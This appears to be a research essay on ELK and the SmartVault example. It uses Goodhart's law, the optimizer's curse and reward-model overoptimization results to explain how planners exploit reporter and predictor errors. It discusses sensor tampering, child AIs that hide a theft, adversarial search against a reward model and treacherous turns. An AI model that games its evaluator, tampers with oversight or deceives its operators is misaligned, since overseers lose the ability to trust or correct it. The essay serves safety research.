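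Training shifts the distribution of a learned planner's proposals according to which earlier ones the system accepted, so the planner can learn patterns in the reporter's answers, including the mistaken ones.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

When a maximizer picks the option with the highest score, that option tends to turn out worse than its score, even if the scores are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is disproportionately likely to be too high.

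*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in two steps. Disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. Since no option is truly better than the best, disappointment is at least the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value. Since the chosen option has the highest estimate, that difference is at least the best option's estimate minus its true value. This last quantity is zero on average, so the expected disappointment is zero or more.

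Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options with the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten options it rises to 1.54. It is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then chosen more often. But with three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which originally gave 0.22. Positive correlation between the estimates also reduces the disappointment, since an error common to all the options does not affect which one ranks highest.

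Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior before choosing. In the SmartVault example, a planner that knew *e* and *g* would calculate that the diamond has only a 1 in 11 chance of being safe when the reporter answers "safe", and could decline to act. But it would need to know both rates for the plans it actually searches. Ben-Haim raises this objection, that the remedy needs a source for its probability distributions. And if every accepted plan has the same 1 in 11 chance, the correction gives the owner reason to distrust all of them but doesn't identify the good one.

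The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms behind the law. They consider a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a proxy *M*, and permits every state in which *M* exceeds some threshold. In the planner's case, *G* is the diamond's safety and *M* is the reporter's answer.

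In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy selects partly for noise, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with any inexact measure. The effect is often mild, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy then adds, on average, Var(goal)/(Var(goal) + Var(noise)) points of the goal, or half a point if the two variances are equal. The plans a planner selects for their high scores are therefore worse than those scores suggest, on average, but higher-scoring plans are still better on average than lower-scoring ones.

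Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. States with an extreme proxy value may differ from the ordinary states in which people observed the relation between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this into two cases. The learned relation may be a simplification that was accurate enough in the original region, as when a straight line fits the middle of a curve. Or the relation itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. A reporter that compares two of the predictor's nodes could fail in either way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

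Both forms need only a threshold and a set of states to select from. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form arises when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as tampering with the vault's camera does. The adversarial form involves another agent whose aims differ from the regulator's, and it applies mainly to learned planners.

### Why the tail of the errors matters

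More selection keeps improving the outcome when the noise is normally distributed, but in the 10-in-11 example the planner mostly selects errors. The two cases differ in the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare compared with large true values.

Suppose the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution. The reporter scores each plan at its true value, except for 1 plan in 100,000, which it scores 10 points too high. The planner sets a minimum score and picks at random among the plans that reach it.

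| Minimum score | Share of accepted plans with a wrong score | Average true value of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.26 |
| 3.5 | 4% | 3.60 |
| 4 | 24% | 3.21 |
| 4.5 | 75% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.14 |

With the same reporter, raising the minimum from 3 to 3.5 improves the outcome, but raising it from 4 to 5 ruins it, because plans whose true value is 5 are about 35 times rarer than the errors.

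*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens in the limit. It writes the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* the error, and considers an optimizer that accepts any action with *U* above a threshold *t*. The paper notes that this could describe an agent that takes random acceptable actions, which is close to the filtering planner. If *X* and *V* are independent and *X* has a sufficiently heavier tail than *V*, then as *t* grows, the average true value of accepted actions returns to the average before any selection. The score keeps rising, and all of the rise is error. A variable is heavy-tailed if its large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, and when a sum of such variables is very large, the usual cause is one extreme term. If *X* is instead independent of *V* with a tail that falls off faster than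 any exponential, the average true value grows without limit, provided *V* has no upper bound.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, in the same additive model, the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top values of the measure if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. A planner choosing among its highest-scoring plans would then do better to prefer those with lower scores.

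These theorems concern limits, and a real planner stops before the limit. In the small model above, the error never exceeds 10, so its tail is technically light and the average true value rises again once the minimum passes 10, but this doesn't help an owner who set the minimum at 5. For their threshold results, Kwa and colleagues also assume that error and true value are independent, which they say seems not to hold in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and classifies cases by how strongly optimization hurts. A yes/no reporter is an awkward limiting case for all of this work, because a false "safe" gets the same score as a true one, so no threshold can separate them.

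Keeping the planner close to a trusted distribution may not stop it from exploiting errors. In language-model training, engineers often keep the trained system close to the original by limiting the KL divergence, which is the average of log(*Q*/*P*) over the trained system's outputs, where *Q* and *P* are the probabilities that the trained and original systems give each output. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail for graded scores. If the error in the score is heavy-tailed, some system has an arbitrarily high average score at a divergence close to zero, while doing no better in true value than the original. Such a system can raise its average by producing extremely overrated outputs on rare occasions.

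For yes/no errors, a limit on KL divergence is also a weaker guarantee than a limit on the factor *c*. In the formula Gao and colleagues use, picking the best of *n* samples gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 5 this is 0.81 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the best-of-5 planner makes a bad pick at most 5 times in 100,000. But a planner that picks plans falsely reported as "safe" 10% of the time, and otherwise samples from the original distribution, has a divergence of only 0.83 nats. KL divergence is an average over plans, so it can stay small even when one tiny set of plans becomes 10,000 times more likely. Quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum, limit *c* itself.

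### A planner that learns from the reporter

A planner that samples at random needs about 1/ε draws to find an error. A planner with feedback can need far fewer, since each answer can guide the next proposal. Suppose engineers train the planner by rewarding proposals that get a "safe" answer. In the SmartVault example, the first proposal to earn a reward is bad 10 times in 11. Training then makes similar proposals more likely, and if they exploit the same mistake, false "safe" answers soon stop being rare. The number of draws does not limit how large the factor *c*, measured against the original distribution, can grow.

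Kwa and colleagues ran a directed search of this kind against Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a text. They used a gradient-based method that repeatedly swaps words in a text to raise its score. After 1,000 rounds, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for texts from an ordinary chat model. The chat model would produce that text with a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁵⁸², so no practical amount of random sampling would have found it. This reward model held up fairly well, since the gain in score was modest, but the search had found a text completely outside the model's usual inputs.

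A learned planner can count as an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. They reserve the adversarial form of Goodhart's law for agents whose goals differ from the regulator's, but they include cases in which the regulator created the difference. They call these "cobra effects", after the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An engineer who rewards a planner for "safe" answers sets up the same kind of incentive, even if the planner starts with no hostile aim and does not represent the reporter as something to fool. A planner with an explicit model of the reporter could go further and work out in advance which plans would get a false "safe" answer.

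### Measurements on reward models

Experimenters have measured the effect of search most carefully on reward models for language models. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which one answer is labeled as better. Developers then use the scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model to score higher. An experimenter would need new human ratings at every stage to know how good the chosen answers really are, which is expensive.

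Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a larger reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, and kept the rest for validation. They optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, either by picking the best of *n* samples or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores.

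The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, so searching twice as far as the best point erases the gain. For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well for searches of up to 60,000.

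Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning only made the process stop earlier. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed regressional error would leave the gold score rising. They do not think their models were capable of adversarial strategies, and warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are.

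These experiments used GPT-3-era models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They mainly studied how the best achievable result depends on the amount of training data, which they varied from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe this relationship cleanly. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and, for each proxy, found the search width at which the gold score peaked.

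The peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that proxy alone does not settle the exact form, but the square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the square-root form explained somewhat less of the variation, around 95% to 96%. They did not train a language model against the proxies. Their alternative to best-of-*n* only reweights the same 8,192 answers to imitate reinforcement learning.

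They also derive the form from a simple model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If *m* is the number of comparisons, *p* the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pm*)}).

A wider search raises *K*, but past a certain point the amount of data limits the gain. Doubling the gain then requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need around 10¹².

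Aouad and colleagues recommend that *K* grow about as fast as log(*pm*). For best-of-*n* search, *K* is roughly log *n* − 1, so the useful number of samples grows about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, although the gap between their upper and lower bounds means it could grow as slowly as the square root of that number. The selection bound also implies proportional growth. After *m* clean checks, the limit on ε is about 3/*m*, so *n*ε stays below 1 only while *n* is under *m*/3. By either calculation, a planner that searches a thousand times more plans needs at least about a thousand times more labeled cases to justify the larger search.

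To examine the tails directly, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random texts with each of two reward models, one of them Starling, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, which would be good news for those reward models under moderate optimization. Kwa and colleagues expect that later reward models may be different, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the world.

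Some methods reduce the damage. Aouad and colleagues mention deliberately pessimistic scores and using several reward models together. Both help for the same reason a second reporter would, and only to the extent that the models' mistakes differ. Gao and colleagues analyze collecting fresh labels between rounds of training. In their formula, this raises the final gold score but does not change the regressional part of the loss.

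### From reward models to reporters

The selection bound holds for any grader, including a reporter. Reward models and reporters also share the conditions that produce extremal Goodhart, since engineers train both on a limited set of labeled cases and an optimizer then moves away from those cases. It would be surprising if a learned reporter were immune to an effect that has appeared in reward models from 3 million to 4 billion parameters.

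The curves themselves do not carry over to reporters, so Gao and colleagues' α and β give no estimate of how many plans an owner can safely search with a given reporter. A reward model predicts what people would prefer based on a finished text, which often lacks the information needed to determine the right answer. A reporter reads the predictor's latent state, which in the cases that concern ARC contains the fact in question. An ideal direct translator would therefore have no translation errors for a search to find, whereas even a very good reward model can still be wrong.

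Averages also hide more in the SmartVault than in a chatbot. The gold score is a mean over many answers, so most answers may still be acceptable when it falls from its peak, but the vault's owner has only one diamond, and a single bad plan can lose it. A language model's typical answer is usually decent before any selection, so a best-of-16 search is enough for many purposes. A random plan for the vault is typically worthless, so the planner has to search widely to find one that works, and by then it will have come across many of the reporter's errors.

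A planner has less freedom to exploit a reporter than an attacker has to exploit a reward model. The attacker can choose any text, as Kwa and colleagues did in their directed search, but the planner can present the reporter with a latent state only if some action sequence leads the predictor to compute it. Some of the reporter's errors may be on states that no plan produces, and those errors are harmless. Their number depends on the predictor and on the range of the actuators, which is wide in the SmartVault.

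## When the reporter is faithful and the predictor is wrong

Suppose engineers build an ideal direct translator, so the planner's search has no translation errors to find. The planner still chooses among the predictor's latent states rather than among real outcomes, and a faithful reporter passes on any mistakes those states contain.

Suppose one of the vault's actuators can chill the steel door. In the predictor's training runs, a colder door was slightly harder to force, and no run went below −20 °C. The planner proposes −80 °C. The predictor extrapolates and predicts that the robbers will give up, so its latent state represents the diamond as still on the pedestal. But steel can turn brittle in extreme cold, and the robbers break the door with a hammer. When the planner asks whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal, the reporter answers "yes", which is false even though it honestly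 reports the predictor's latent state.

The bound of *c*ε on the chance of a bad pick also covers these errors if ε is the share of plans that the predictor wrongly expects to work. Perfect translation doesn't reduce that share. The planner checks both the predicted video and the reporter's answer, but both come from the same latent state, so a plan that passes one check because of a wrong forecast will usually pass the other too.

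As with the reporter's errors, half of the accepted plans can be bad even when the predictor is right about nearly all plans. This happens if it wrongly predicts success as often as it correctly predicts it. The problem is worse for the long, complicated plans that the owner built the vault for. If the predictor gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and an error on any step makes the whole forecast wrong, it forecasts about 90% of 100-step plans correctly but only 37% of 1,000-step plans.

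### Errors that the camera would not reveal

Christiano and colleagues infer the predictor's hidden knowledge of tampering from its correct forecasts of the video. This inference fails for the chilled door, because the predictor forecasts a diamond and the camera will show an empty pedestal. The recording will come too late to save this diamond, but engineers can train the predictor on it, and the predictor should not make the same mistake again.

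Even a correct forecast of the video shows only that the predictor has learned what affects the video. It may still lack a correct representation of a fact that no sensor will ever register, and more sensor data will not supply one.

*Is ELK enough?*, a post from February 2022, builds its examples from such facts. The first is the permanent false feed described earlier, which the post calls "going into the matrix". This example covers a large set of plans, since anything can happen to the diamond afterwards. Ideally, the reporter would answer "no" for the plans where somebody then steals the diamond and "yes" for the others.

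But an ideal translator answers "yes" on all of them if the predictor is what the post calls "lazy", meaning that it uses its variable for the diamond to represent the diamond in the feed as well. This saves computation without reducing accuracy. The post claims that such a predictor is possible and efficient, which is enough for a worst-case analysis, but not that it is likely.

In the case of the faulty dictionary that compared two of the predictor's nodes, other variables in the latent state still represented the diamond as being in the robber's pack, so a better translator could have reported its location. The lazy predictor, however, has no variable for the real diamond. One could object that it therefore has no belief about the diamond rather than a false one, and that the honest answer is "unknown". A reporter that could give this answer would help, provided it could tell that the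 diamond variable no longer represented the real diamond.

The example as told also gives a planner little reason to choose the plan. The feed copies what would have happened if the vault had done nothing, so it looks good only if the diamond was never in danger, in which case doing nothing looks equally good. A planner that accepts any plan that passes could still pick this one, but a planner that ranks plans by their video would not prefer it. If robbers were coming, the copied feed would show the robbery. A plan that instead played a recording of a quiet day would then rank above doing nothing, and a lazy predictor could reuse its diamond variable for the recording just as easily.

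The post's remedy for this first example is to ask the translator whether anything has tampered with the sensors. The predictor can stop modeling the real diamond without losing accuracy only if it represents the fact that the sensors will never again depend on the diamond. So it must represent the tampering, and an ideal translator would report the tampering when asked.

In the second example, the predictor lacks this knowledge too. The plan builds a "child AI" smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot foresee what the child will do, only that the sensors will show what they would have shown if the vault had done nothing. The post compares this to playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, when you cannot predict his next move but can predict that you will lose. A lazy predictor therefore doesn't need to work out whether the child tampers with the sensors, and may have no variable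 for it. To catch the plan, people would have to ask whether it creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

| Plan | Is the predicted video right? | Ideal translator: "still on the pedestal?" | A question that would expose the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor the camera while the robber leaves, with the diamond still tracked | Yes | No | The same one |
| Chill the door until it breaks | No | Yes | None, since the predictor expects the door to hold |
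| Feed every sensor false data for good, then lose the diamond | Yes | Yes | "Has anything tampered with the sensors?" |
| Build a child AI that takes the diamond and hides the loss | Yes | Yes | "Will the plan create an AI that could tamper with the sensors?" |

In both of the post's examples, people start with a plain question about a physical object and find that they need a more indirect one to judge the plan. Some question would work in each case, so the post does not conclude that the problem is impossible, but it suggests that there are many more such cases. Two examples are weak evidence of how many there are, but they show that an ideal translator can answer a clear question wrongly about a plan that the predictor, in one sense, foresees perfectly.

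### What the planner knows

The comments on *Is ELK enough?* are mainly about who has to know about the theft. The first commenter accepted that a system with a working reporter can give false or uninformative answers about things it does not know. But the commenter argued that the system cannot use what it does not know, and so cannot use it for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can safely act against its operators. The commenter asked how the examples were supposed to lead to disaster and, in the child AI example, why the system that built the child had not applied any safety techniques.

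The post's author replied that the planner and the predictor are separate in the examples, as they are in ARC's report. The planner would prepare the treacherous turn, and the predictor would not know about it, although the predictor could find out if its forecasts required that knowledge.

The first commenter meant the design where the planner is a third head on the shared network. The hope is that nearly all the relevant knowledge is in the shared layers, where the reporter can read it. To be safer, engineers could also give the reporter the planner's activations, weights and outputs.

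The author largely agreed, saying that the examples would not really apply with such access and that the post would become a "hardness result" for ELK without access to the planner. The author added that ARC's report does not state that engineers need this access.

A second commenter objected that ARC's planner is a separate search that grades plans by the reporter's answers. The first commenter replied that a separate planner was "so obviously doomed" in the worst case, because it knows how and why it chose its actions while the predictor is given only the actions. This is compatible with the first commenter's other claim, that an AI cannot exploit what it does not know. That claim applies when the reporter can read the whole system's knowledge, but with a separate planner it can read only the predictor's.

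The commenter compared the problem to plagiarism, which is easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished text. A teacher who sees only the essay might have to compare it with a million books, but one who also has the student's notes needs to check only the book the student copied. Similarly, access to the planner's activations could narrow the reporter's search. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that ARC also thinks that in theory the overseers would have to search over every computation the planner might have done, but that in practice shared weights or activations would give them hints.

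ARC's wider hope for ELK also fits this kind of design. ARC would like to train AI systems to propose actions that people approve of, and to use ELK to give people the facts they need to judge those actions. The reporter would then read the same system that proposes the actions.

### Planners that know nothing

Reading the planner helps when it represents something the predictor missed. For example, a learned planner might represent that the steel is brittle and pick the chilled door for that reason. The knowledge would then be there to translate, but engineers would still need the reporter to translate it correctly, which is the ELK problem again for a second network.

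ARC's simplest planner could be a loop that goes through every action sequence, runs the predictor and the reporter on each one, and keeps the best. Giving the reporter full access to this planner would reveal only which sequence it is currently trying. If that sequence chills the door to −80 °C, the door will break, but neither the loop, the predictor nor the reporter represents this. The planner selects the plan anyway, because it ranks a wrong forecast of success as high as a correct one.

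The second commenter came close to this point. They asked why a planner that chooses by the reporter's answers would be under pressure to pick something secretly bad, and whether the reason was that optimization degrades the predictor's own understanding of the situation, even when the reporter is an honest translator. The first commenter questioned whether the planner chooses this way, and repeated that a separate planner would know things the predictor does not. That reply addresses a planner with this extra knowledge but leaves open the case of a planner without it.

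A planner trained by reward falls between the two. If chilling the door earned good scores, the planner may learn to chill doors without learning to represent what cold does to steel. Its activations would show the habit, which might make an engineer suspicious, but they would not contain the answer to the question about the diamond.

Still, the first commenter's argument shows that the danger is limited. A treacherous turn takes many coordinated steps, each chosen to serve a hidden aim, but a blind search has no such aim and nothing coordinates the predictor's errors. Unless the scoring somehow rewards them, a long series of errors that all favor the same harmful result should be much rarer than a single error that loses the diamond. An owner with a blind planner should therefore worry less about a scheme than about the search picking, from a great many possible plans, one that accidentally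 loses the diamond through a single error.

### Why ARC does not count these errors against the reporter

Under ARC's criterion, a reporter fails only if the model's latent knowledge shows that another answer is better. With the chilled door, that knowledge supports no better answer than "yes", so the error counts against the predictor. This is reasonable, because no method of training a reporter could correct such errors in general. Suppose that plans *a*₁ and *a*₂ lead to the same latent state, so that F(*o*, *a*₁) = F(*o*, *a*₂), but *a*₁ keeps the diamond safe and *a*₂ loses it. A reporter that receives only the latent state and the question must give the same answer for both plans, so it is wrong about one of them. If ELK required true answers here, this flaw in the predictor would make it unsolvable.

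The lazy predictor is a harder case for the criterion. Its inputs might contain enough information to work out where the real diamond goes, but it doesn't do the necessary computation. It therefore doesn't "know" the better answer in the sense of having computed it, although it could have. *Is ELK enough?* stresses that the plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond. A reporter that could make the predictor do extra computation might recover the location, but one that only reads a finished latent state cannot.

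A researcher can use the criterion to judge whether an elicitation method works. But the diamond's owner wants to know whether to carry out a plan, and for that it matters little whether a false "yes" came from an error in the reporter or in the predictor.

### Planners that exploit learned models

Engineers in model-based reinforcement learning have long dealt with wrong predictors. Their systems learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then use it to choose actions or train a controller. The learned model corresponds to the predictor. There is normally no reporter, and the system treats the model's forecasts as accurate, much as it would if an ideal translator had reported them.

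Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give an early and clear example in *World Models*. They used a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves, trained a network to predict how the game continues, and then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model. They trained the controller by evolutionary search, which tries many versions and moves toward those that score well.

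In some runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. None of this works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to the model's internal state as well as its picture of the room, which gave it more ways to make the model predict wrongly.

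A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters each of the model's predictions. Raising it reduced the problem, because a more random model is harder to exploit.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score about 210 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures a nearly perfect score in the model went with a real score no better than chance. The search is not the only cause. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters hardly fire whatever the player does, so a controller can do well in the model without learning anything. The scores also varied a lot from game to game. But the runs with vanishing fireballs do exploit the model, and the search that found them did not represent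 the difference between the model and the game.

Suppose Ha and Schmidhuber had attached an ideal direct translator to their model and asked it whether a fireball was coming. In those runs, the translator would have answered "no" just before a fireball hit the player in the real game, even though it reported the model's state correctly.

The best temperature was one at which the model understated the real score. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only because they could play the real game at each setting and compare the scores. The owner of the vault would need a similar test, such as a replica with a worthless stone in it, where people could carry out the selected plans and then go in and look. These trials would correct the predictor's errors about chilled doors. If a plan falsified the sensors but could not deceive the people who went in, the trials would also record where the stone really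 was, which sensor data cannot do.

### Penalties for uncertainty

When trials are impossible or too dangerous, engineers usually make the planner assume a worse outcome than the model predicts wherever the model has little basis for its forecast.

Let *u*(*s*, *a*) be an upper limit on the model's error for one step, in the sense that no event's predicted probability is off by more than *u* when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. Imagine the predicted and the real course of events running side by side from the same start. One can match them up so that, at each step, they separate with a probability of at most *u*. As long as they have not separated, the diamond is in the same place in both. The chance that they separate at some point is at most the sum of the *u* values that the model expects along the way, so

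real chance that the diamond is safe ≥ predicted chance − expected sum of *u*.

A pessimistic planner maximizes the right-hand side. Take two plans for the vault, with invented numbers.

| Plan | Predicted chance that the diamond is safe | Expected sum of *u* | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chill the door to −80 °C | 99% | 60% | 39% |
| Chill the door to −15 °C and close the inner gate | 92% | 4% | 88% |

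An ordinary planner picks the −80 °C plan and loses the diamond, while the pessimistic planner picks the other plan. This guarantee holds for every plan separately, so unlike the bound *c*ε, it does not weaken as the search widens.

Finding a *u* that is never too low is difficult. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where a system has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. It trains an ensemble of networks on the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is, and the planner subtracts a multiple of the largest uncertainty from the predicted reward. This did better than a similar method without the penalty in most of the paper's tests. But the networks' uncertainty is only an estimate of *u*, and the theorem does not hold if the estimate is too low.

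Another common estimate is the disagreement among the networks, which tends to be greater where they have less data. They would probably disagree about the −80 °C plan, since networks extrapolating from −20 °C are likely to make different predictions. But if every network has learned that colder doors are stronger, they may all confidently predict that the door will hold. If a planner rejects every plan on which the networks disagree, the errors that remain will be the ones they share.

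Offline model-based optimization has the same problem in a simpler form. Engineers have a fixed list of designs, such as molecules or robot bodies, with a measured quality for each. They fit a model to the list and search for a new design that the model rates highly. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) run part of this search during training. They train the model to give lower ratings to the designs the search finds, while keeping its ratings up on the designs in the data. This makes the model less likely to overrate the designs a planner would pick, but the training doesn't show which of those designs are bad, so the model also marks down good ones. If a vault needs an unusual plan to stop an unusual robbery, its planner may never find that plan.

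For the plans in *Is ELK enough?*, this kind of penalty can even backfire. If engineers train the predictors on sensor data and measure *u* by how well they forecast the sensors, a plan that replaces every feed with a recording has very little uncertainty once the recording starts. All the networks in an ensemble would agree, correctly, on what the cameras will show. A real defense against robbers is much more uncertain, since nobody can be sure how a struggle will end, so the penalty favors the recording. To penalize the recording, engineers would have to measure uncertainty about the diamond itself, which they can't do with a predictor that has stopped tracking the diamond.

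## What worst-case correctness would require of the reporter

Even if the predictor were never wrong, a planner could exploit mistakes in the reporter's translation. The standard for solving ELK in ARC's report is close to what a planner's owner needs, but not quite the same.

Christiano and colleagues start from an "unaligned benchmark", a model that engineers could train without considering ELK. Anyone who claims to have solved ELK must supply a modified model that does the same job and also answers questions in ordinary language. Training it can't take much more computation than training the benchmark. The trained model must also meet three conditions.

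1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as the benchmark's.
3. When somebody does ask a question, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The limits on running time and loss ensure that an honest vault is not much slower than a dishonest one and guards the diamond about as well. Otherwise, somebody would have a reason to build the dishonest one.

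The condition on answers is harder to apply, because nobody has a formal definition of what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues rely on informal signs. The question should concern something concrete, such as the diamond, and the two answers should differ greatly. The model should understand how people use the words, and some feature of its computation should track the diamond and improve its predictions by doing so. They leave the final judgment to people and do not expect a formal definition before there is a solution. Researchers can therefore use the condition to judge proposals on paper, but not to test a finished reporter.

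### Worst cases over predictors and over states

ARC's worst-case standard for ELK requires a training method that works for a model "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues look for such a method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker wins if the predictor is possible, however unlikely. They chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another.

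A planner adds a different kind of worst case, in which the predictor and the reporter are fixed and the planner searches over the states that action sequences can produce.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a training method always yields a reporter that mistranslates exactly one reachable state in a billion, whatever the predictor is like. The method is very robust to differences between predictors, but a planner that ranks that state first will choose it every time. Now suppose engineers somehow checked every reachable state of today's predictor and found no mistakes. That guarantee would no longer hold once they trained the predictor further. They might well have to, because Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor may need repeated training on increasingly sophisticated plans before it can forecast their consequences.

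An owner who plans with the reporter needs both kinds of guarantee. Nobody can check the answers on all reachable states, so the owner's confidence has to come from the training method. Engineers do not know how their predictor represents the diamond, so the method has to work for any representation that training might produce. Because a planner will search these states, the method has to produce a reporter with no exploitable mistakes.

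Read literally, ARC's condition on answers already demands this for mistakes the model knows about, because it mentions no distribution of inputs and a breaker can win with a single input. But Christiano and colleagues set aside some errors, such as those of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", because they expect ordinary regularization, which discourages needless complexity, to prevent them. That is a reasonable way to decide which training problems to study, but it does not tell an owner whether regularization has removed every error that a search could find.

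It was uncertain from the start whether any method could meet the standard for every predictor. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. After about nine months of work, when ARC had judged the entries to its contest, he lowered his estimate that ELK is solvable to about a third. By then he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not run into a fundamental obstacle. These estimates are rough guesses from several years ago, and they don't measure how a reporter would fare against a planner.

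### From few errors to none

This time, let *E* be the set of plans that get a false "safe" answer because of a translation error. An owner could require any of the following, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Requirement | In symbols | How a bad plan can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors on ordinary states | *P*(*E*) ≤ ε, for plans from ordinary runs | The planner leaves the ordinary states |
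| Few errors on selected states | *Q*(*E*) ≤ δ, for the plans this planner finally picks | Somebody changes the planner, the reporter or the length of the search |
| No errors on reachable states | *E* contains no plan the planner can propose | The predictor is wrong, or nobody asked about the harm |

Engineers can measure the error rate on ordinary states by validation. The error rate on states the planner selects is harder to measure, partly because it depends on the reporter. If engineers correct the reporter's answer about the plan that the planner picked, the planner picks a different plan, and the old measurement no longer applies.

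An owner who knows exactly which planner will run, and for how long, needs only a low error rate on that planner's picks. For a short random search, the selection bound can guarantee this from the ordinary error rate. The reporter must make no errors at all if the owner wants to use it with any planner and any amount of search, which is roughly the situation of someone who expects AI systems to keep improving.

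### False alarms

The safety requirement concerns only false "safe" answers. A reporter that always answers "not safe" never gives one, so it satisfies even the strongest requirement in the table. But it is useless, because the planner discards every plan and the vault does nothing when the robbers come. ARC's standard excludes this reporter because the model's latent knowledge implies that "safe" is the better answer for a plan that protects the diamond.

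Reporters that reject some good plans fall between this reporter and a perfect one. If a reporter makes no false "safe" errors, rejecting good plans only makes the search longer. If it makes even a few such errors, rejecting good plans also reduces safety, because it leaves fewer good plans among those it accepts. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000,000 protects the diamond and 1 in 1,000,000,000 gets a false "safe" answer. The planner takes the first plan that passes.

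| Share of good plans that the reporter accepts | Average number of plans searched | Chance that the accepted plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 million | 1% |
| 1% | 91 million | 9% |
| 0.1% | 500 million | 50% |

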